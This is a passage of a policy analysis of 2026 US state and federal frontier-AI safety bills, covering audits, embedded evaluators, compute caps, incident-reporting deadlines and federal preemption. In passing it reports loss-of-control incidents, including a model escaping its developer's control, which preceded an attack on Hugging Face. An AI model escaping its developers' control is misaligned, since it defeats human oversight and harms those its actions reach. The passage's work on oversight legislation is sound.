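OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to Developments Today, Anthropic said the bill's requirements resembled safety testing that leading companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic had made the same argument for SB 53, but this time it applied to a duty that legislators in California and New York had dropped. The argument was partly justified, because outsiders were already testing several companies' models, but such testing isn't an audit of compliance. The closest precedent is the yearly outside review of procedures that Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. So at least one lab had already accepted the basic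 idea, although it could set the scope of the review and withdraw the promise.

Illinois went beyond what most labs did, but not far beyond what the most careful one had promised. For the audit, for example, the drafters chose the best existing practice instead of the common one. Industry may now be following the law's lead. The White House accord that six companies signed that September, almost three months after Pritzker signed SB 315, also calls for an independent external auditor.

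Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in mid-2025, would also require third-party audits, but a CSIS study covering the period to June 2026 reported that the bill was not close to final approval. Massachusetts's S. 2630 follows SB 53 in requiring only that developers disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

### California's AB 1

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It is only a proposal, and the new legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until January 4, 2027. The bill would amend SB 53 and rename it. Its main duties, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), are considerably stricter than those in the current law:

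- Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.
- The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers to provide independent oversight.
- More incidents would count as critical, including the kinds of loss of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

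The bill also strengthens whistleblower protections. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in another *RTFB* post, published the day after the bill, that it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current figure. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a separate catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | AB 1 (California, proposed) |
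|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Required outside check | None | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Evaluators the state assigns |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |

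The new definition of a large developer would matter most for well-funded startups. A company that spends $2 billion a year on training and has no product to sell is exempt from most of SB 53's duties because it has no revenue, but it would have to meet all of AB 1's duties.

State-assigned evaluators would also avoid the worst problem with the Illinois audits, which is that a company can shop around for a lenient auditor. They could notice trouble as it happened, whereas a yearly auditor might arrive eleven months later. But the state would have to find qualified people willing to work for what it pays, and companies will worry about trade secrets leaking.

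The emergency orders revive an idea that legislators seemed to have abandoned. CSIS observed that they had left SB 1047's shutdown requirement out of the newer bills in four states. Mowshowitz discusses the new power under the heading "Emergency Shutdown". It would have officials act during an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have made every developer prepare for a shutdown in advance.

### SB 27 and the pace of development

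Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It has much less to do with SB 53. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also cap the computing power that developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

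The Office of Emergency Services could set these limits and require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. It could also delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. Before taking any of these steps, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could lead to limits on the speed of AI progress and even absolute limits on what models can do.

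Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to develop new models, 35,000 to serve customers and 5,000 for safety work. If the state capped development at 50% and required at least 10% for safety, the developer would have to move at least 10,000 chips out of development and add at least 5,000 to safety. But if it owned 200,000 chips a year later, it could use 100,000 for development, up from 60,000 before the cap. A cap on the share of chips used for development therefore slows a company only relative to what it would otherwise have done. It also hurts a company with few customers more than one with many, because the company with few customers has little other use for its chips. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that AB 1 seemed good but that he was worried about these fractional caps.

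Other bills from the same day go further still. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a proposal to make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

### A different argument for the new bills

Wiener defended SB 53 by pointing out that companies had already promised to do what it required. Supporters of the 2027 bills mostly argue that companies can't be relied on. Bauer-Kahan's office complains that the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to report them. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said "companies largely are not doing"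 some basic safety practices. Adler said this was because no company is willing to risk falling behind its competitors.

This gives up the tactic's main advantage. An opponent of SB 27 can truthfully say that nobody has run an AI company under a computing cap, just as opponents of the 2024 model bill could say that nobody had applied for one of its permits. Legislators would have to give evidence that the cap is workable or argue that the danger justifies the risk that it isn't.

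The bills are still fairly close to what one lab has recommended. Like the bills, Amodei's November proposals included embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If the drafters drew on those proposals, they were following a lab's advice about what the law should say, very little of which was established practice. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bills, according to Mowshowitz, but their views don't commit their employers.

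### Did Anthropic go on to promote stronger bills?

Amodei defended the compromise over SB 53 partly by claiming that it had let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Massachusetts and four other states, and play a key role in passing Illinois's law. If he is right, this is good evidence that accepting a modest law did not stop the company from asking for more.

The Illinois part of the claim is the best supported. Anthropic supported SB 315, and its audit requirement makes the law stronger than either earlier state law. It is harder to establish that the company's role was "key", because OpenAI also backed the bill, LegiScan describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and Pritzker had announced in advance that he would sign it.

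Massachusetts is a poor example if Amodei meant S. 2630, which, according to CSIS, treats outside evaluation the same way as SB 53. CSIS's comparison included no bills from Florida, Tennessee, Utah or Louisiana. None of these five states had enacted a comparable law by July, when Illinois became the third state to do so. This doesn't contradict Amodei, since a company can promote a bill that fails, but Illinois is his only clear success so far.

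According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". A company can support a third such law because it wants stronger rules or because it wants every state to adopt the same rules and go no further. The Illinois law follows the shared template but also requires an audit, so OpenAI's endorsement doesn't show which it cared about more.

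### The first law or the events of 2026?

One explanation for the stronger measures is that legislators could build on SB 53. Illinois legislators already had a definition of a frontier developer and a list of what a framework should cover, so they could concentrate on what to add. SB 53 had also established that developers must follow their published frameworks, which provided a requirement for compliance audits to check. In California, Bauer-Kahan's bill directly amends SB 53, and Encode, which sponsored that law, is also sponsoring her bill.

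SB 53 may have helped most by failing to require a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold, which gave supporters of a stronger law a specific gap to close. Bauer-Kahan's office cites the attack as a reason for AB 1. OpenAI itself had asked California in August to extend the law to models still in testing. Without SB 53, the attack would still have alarmed people, but they would have had no obvious clause to fix.

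The other explanation is that events made stricter rules politically acceptable. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier, and that he would not have endorsed such a bill then. The Trump administration's reaction to Mythos supports this explanation. The administration was hostile to regulation and had no earlier federal law to build on, yet CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said models should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

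The timing rules out some versions of both explanations. Legislators in California, New York and Michigan had all proposed compulsory audits in 2025, so events did not create the idea. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the Illinois law, since the legislature had finished with the bill by the end of May. Mythos could have influenced legislators there, and so could President Trump's decision to cancel a plan for the federal government to vet frontier models, which came only days before the bill moved forward.

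New York and Illinois both had California's SB 53 as a model. In December 2025, four months before Mythos, Governor Hochul used it to replace a much stricter bill, and New York ended up with almost the same law as California. In May 2026, after Mythos, Illinois legislators copied the same text and added the audit that New York had dropped. New York's example suggests that having a first law isn't enough to produce stronger ones. SB 53 seems instead to have limited what New York's law required.

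Two states are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Hochul and Pritzker may want different things, and by 2026 OpenAI was supporting an audit requirement. Events alone weren't enough, either. Michigan's audit bill was still stalled in June, and the White House's plan for reviewing models became a voluntary program.

Most likely, SB 53 shaped the form of the later measures, and events mostly determined how strict they were. The evidence for SB 53's influence is strong, because Illinois copied so much of its text. The evidence for the role of events is weaker, but that explanation fits the difference between New York and Illinois, as well as SB 27, which borrows little from SB 53. A legislator who passes a modest law should therefore not count on a stronger one following unless something creates demand for it.

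Copying a law can also spread its weaknesses. If Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, its faster deadline, like California's, would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Illinois legislators would then have to fix the definition separately, while California's may do so through AB 1.

AB 1 and SB 27 have better political prospects than SB 1047 had. Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both, and Mowshowitz says they carry out the recommendations of a recent report by Newsom's administration and in places go further. Focal News reports that both Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI rules, though that isn't a promise to sign these two bills. The bills could also change before a final vote, since SB 53's audit clause was removed less than two months after a committee approved it in July 2025.

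## Could a federal law turn the minimum into a maximum?

It could, and three federal drafts that circulated between June and October 2026 would have done so to different degrees. SB 53 was easier to defend as a modest start because California could strengthen it later and other states could go further, as Illinois did. If Congress copied SB 53 and displaced state law on the same subjects, only Congress or an agency it empowered could raise the requirements.

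California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, while from January 2027 New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. If Congress set 15 days as the minimum standard, developers would still have to meet the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois. If it also barred states from requiring faster reports, developers there would have 12 more days to report, and the 24-hour deadline proposed in California's AB 1 could not take effect.

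In June 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed a Senate proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years and suggested a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In support, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies although no federal law required it. A year later, congressional drafters copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word into a federal draft (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

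### ARI's case against a federal SB 53

In November 2025 ARI called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objected that nobody systematically checks compliance, and that a developer could satisfy the law by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. ARI also wrote that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model that people were already using. That is true unless the company had promised to do so in its framework.

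ARI also wanted the government to have emergency powers, since audits and standards may work too slowly to stop a sudden danger. It wanted a federal agency to be able to change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

Most of these complaints also apply to SB 53 as a state law, but the one about updating applies mainly to a federal copy. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so it can fairly easily revisit an outdated law. Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree that it should. Its record on AI supports ARI's point, since by early December 2026 it had not passed a safety law for frontier developers.

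### The case for one national rule

Many companies want a single federal rule to avoid complying with a patchwork of state laws, and Trump administration officials argue that preemption would help innovation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The patchwork complaint was fairly weak in 2026, since a developer could usually comply with the three similar state laws by following the strictest. It would strengthen if California passed AB 1 and SB 27 and other states passed different laws.

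Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, argues more persuasively that the federal government can do things states can't. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law doesn't explicitly let any agency define those standards. A federal agency could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of auditors who were too lenient. It could also demand better safety frameworks. As Bullock notes, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document, and California has no realistic way to make the company match its competitors.

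He also thinks the government should build expertise before it needs it. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock objects that officials improvised the decision under powers meant for other things and gave the company no due process, though he doesn't take a position on whether the decision itself was wise.

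Congress could do all of this without displacing state law. For example, a federal agency could license auditors while Illinois kept its own audit rules. The reason to combine federal safety rules with preemption is mostly political. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption in return for federal safety rules. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and has said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level.

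### Three federal drafts

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced its core provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The third text came from Anthropic, which circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The table compares the three texts as they stood at the time.

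| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards? | The Commerce Department, which could require a "minimum quality" for frameworks and system cards | A new under secretary in Commerce, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks | Commerce could not define what counts as a safe model |
| Who licenses outside evaluators? | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing center | The under secretary | Nobody; evaluators would register with Commerce and certify themselves |
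| Who can stop a model? | No official has a clear power to do so | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to review by a court | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Which state laws survive? | General laws and some rules on models already in use, but for three years none specifically on developing AI | All but those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting | Much the same as FRONTIER, but states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
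| Who can update the rules? | Commerce, within limits | The under secretary, within limits | Congress |

The Great American AI Act had the broadest preemption and would have suspended any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock expects that courts would look at a law's effects as well as its wording, so a state couldn't save a rule on how companies train models by rewriting it as a rule on releasing them. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow states to do. Bullock thinks the draft would also have displaced laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on developing AI to make illegal deepfakes.

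The draft's preemption would last three years, longer than companies had been publishing safety frameworks when it came out. Bullock worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and voters perhaps more alarmed. He considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

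Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That fairly describes its effect on the states, but she was wrong to say they would get "nothing in return", because the federal rules would have gone beyond any state's. Commerce could also have raised its requirements by regulation, so the federal standard would not have been fixed at its 2026 level.

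The FRONTIER Act would have displaced much less state law. Its preemption covered only new duties concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But these subjects are central to SB 53, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The summary gives no end date for the preemption. If Congress had passed this version, California probably couldn't have assigned AB 1's embedded evaluators to developers or required them to report incidents within a day. SB 27's limits on computing power might have survived, since they don't clearly fall under any of the three subjects.

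In return, FRONTIER would have required more than SB 53 in several ways:

- Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would also need a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records at any time.
- A loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident without anyone being hurt, so developers would probably have to report an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
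- A developer could be "large" because of how much it spends on AI, with revenue of only $50 million.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that went without a required auditor for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The bill had its own weaknesses. The licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweighed the risk that remained. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could reach opposite conclusions, and a quite dangerous model could pass if its expected benefits were enormous. The under secretary could also exempt more companies by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no authority to lower them.

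An agency that can raise standards may also choose not to, as OSHA's history shows. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. If the Commerce Department set a low minimum for frameworks and states couldn't add to it, the public could have less protection than under state laws alone. Federal rulemaking power makes a legal maximum less dangerous only if the officials in charge want to use it.

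### How a reporting threshold became a limit on blocking models

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) mainly determines what a company has to disclose. If the threshold is too high, the public learns less about smaller dangers. But the threshold takes no power away from the state, because SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model.

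According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded one of the same two figures, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Suppose officials learned that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen in an office building, and expected 40 people to die or fall seriously ill. Because of the threshold, a developer's framework in California doesn't have to cover a risk of this size, and in Anthropic's draft the same threshold would have prevented Commerce from getting a court to block the model.

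Cimino defended the threshold by saying that Anthropic had "pulled [it] directly from existing standards in California law", though he added that it was probably time to reconsider it. The argument from existing law is weakest here. California's legislators accepted those numbers for a disclosure law, and their choice is very weak evidence of how much harm the government should have to expect before it can act.

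Anthropic wasn't the first to use the threshold this way. FRONTIER's emergency orders depend on the same figures and count only harm from a single incident. If a model were about to help criminals carry out 20 separate cyberattacks that each caused $200 million in damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had also tied a ban on releasing models to a casualty and damage threshold. Anthropic's draft differed from FRONTIER mainly in how much the government would have to do once a danger was large enough.

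### Who should have to go to court?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, but it would usually have to comply with the suspension before contesting it.

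Anthropic's draft reversed the order. Commerce would first have to convince a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that this would make a dangerous model very hard to block, and that Anthropic's business interests appeared to have outweighed its safety concerns.

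Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but that the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. The imbalance is real, but Commerce would have to prove the danger to bring the case at all, so a judge could hardly ignore it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

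Bullock objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would need no license. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft required an evaluator who found an imminent risk to tell Commerce within 72 hours, as FRONTIER does, but that helps only if the evaluator looks hard enough to find the risk.

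Anthropic's draft risked creating a legal maximum mainly because it was so rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what made a model safe, and states could no longer set their own rules on the same subjects. Hashim notes that only Congress could then have strengthened the law. He also found some improvements over FRONTIER, including provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. These provisions would have been useful in a law that an agency could update.

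The draft would have displaced state law without letting any agency set standards, which was also weaker than what Anthropic had publicly asked for. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, and quoted Amodei as saying that it was time "to go beyond transparency".

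### Anthropic's reply

Cimino responded within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He compared preemption to federal law on nuclear safety and medical devices, but said that in AI safety it should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He said Anthropic would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still regulate independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut a model down.

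Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act quickly when workers face an urgent danger, with safeguards against abuse of the power. He added that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. The Trump administration might therefore still have been able to repeat its June action against Fable 5, even if Congress had required it to go to court before blocking a model.

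Mowshowitz answered that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Anthropic's worry about abuse is still reasonable, because an official who can suspend a company's main product might threaten to do so for political reasons, and an improvised order had just cut Anthropic off from its customers for a time. But FRONTIER deals with that worry by making orders expire and giving companies a fast appeal, which seems better than making the government wait while a dangerous model stays in use.

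Cimino also said common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. These are two of SB 53's main subjects, so his concessions left a large part of the law open to federal preemption.

### Amodei's five proposals

On November 30, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
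2. Developers would have to submit to testing and audits. In its June framework, Anthropic had proposed that qualified outsiders test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one.
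5. The government would help control the pace of frontier development, which Amodei later described as involving the power to block models on safety grounds.

Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and the company has begun working with some. For the speed limit, however, he asked the law to require more than Anthropic does. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor, while Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A law that copied Anthropic's current practice would therefore require a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends.

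Amodei was also clearer about preemption, writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He added that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness, which rules out a safe harbor.

The words "primarily" and "most areas" still allow some preemption. If the exceptions are the subjects Cimino named in October, Congress could set the only rules on disclosure and incident reporting while leaving states free to regulate everything else. Amodei may have dropped those exceptions since then, but this is unclear from the passage.

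In his December 7 post, Anthropic's CEO repeated that preemption should be mainly a floor, and said the company would support bills that fit its five principles or push for changes to existing bills. According to 凤凰网, he admitted that the company should not have presented the leaked text as something like a complete bill, and that the text's preemption clause was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text himself and that he said his team had gone beyond what he intended.

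That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because several congressional offices had received a draft from Anthropic that would have stopped states from strengthening laws like SB 53, and the company did not promise to change it until it leaked. Legislators who rely on a lab's advice have to consider what its lobbyists send them as well as what its chief executive publishes. Amodei wrote that people would soon be able to see whether Anthropic supported what it said it would.

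### ARI's alternative

In the summer of 2026, ARI set out six conditions for a federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It accepts that developers have most of the technical expertise and should advise the government, but wants public officials to make the final decision about what is safe enough. The conditions are:

- Developers alone must not set safety standards.
- The government must make the standards mandatory and enforce them.
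- Developers must test their models and add adequate safeguards before release, continue testing afterwards, and publish information about the results.
- Clear rules must allow the government to restrict or pause a model in the most serious cases.
- Someone independent must verify that developers meet the standards.
- Congress may displace state laws only narrowly, and only if the federal law meets the other five conditions.

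Under ARI's approach, unlike under SB 53, an agency could penalize a company for inadequate safeguards even if the company had kept all its promises. Existing frameworks could still be useful, since ARI suggested in a 2025 paper that agencies draw minimum safety measures from the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. The government would then decide which practices to require.

ARI differs from both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft on outside checks. It thinks the private market for these checks is too undeveloped, so government should do them at first and gradually hand them over to government-approved private firms. This avoids the problem of companies paying for lenient auditors. But the government would have to quickly hire many people with rare skills. If the agency lacked the staff, its approval might mean little, or releases might wait months for testing.

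Setting the standard would also be difficult. In its conditions, ARI specifies who should decide whether safeguards are adequate, but not how much risk would be acceptable. Critics found the same gap in companies' frameworks. ARI described these as minimum conditions and promised a detailed proposal, so it may have answered the question there. Its preemption rule is easier to apply. Under that rule, a federal law that only required disclosure could not displace any state law on frontier AI, however convenient a single rule might be for companies.

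### The drafts in December 2026

By December, the main federal proposals had moved toward ARI's position on state law. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and add outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

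The sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft by early December, when Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had also revised FRONTIER by then. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In June, Trahan had accepted broad preemption to get a bipartisan bill.

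Preemption could still return. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two of the three senators leading the talks, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, were Republicans. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so they can then choose which bills come to a vote.

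They will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. His administration has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but some conservatives disagree. Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" in June. Democrats may therefore have to choose, as Trahan did, between a federal law that limits the states and no federal law. If they accept some preemption, the safest version would cover only duties that the federal law itself imposes, let an agency strengthen those duties, and expire if the agency failed to act.
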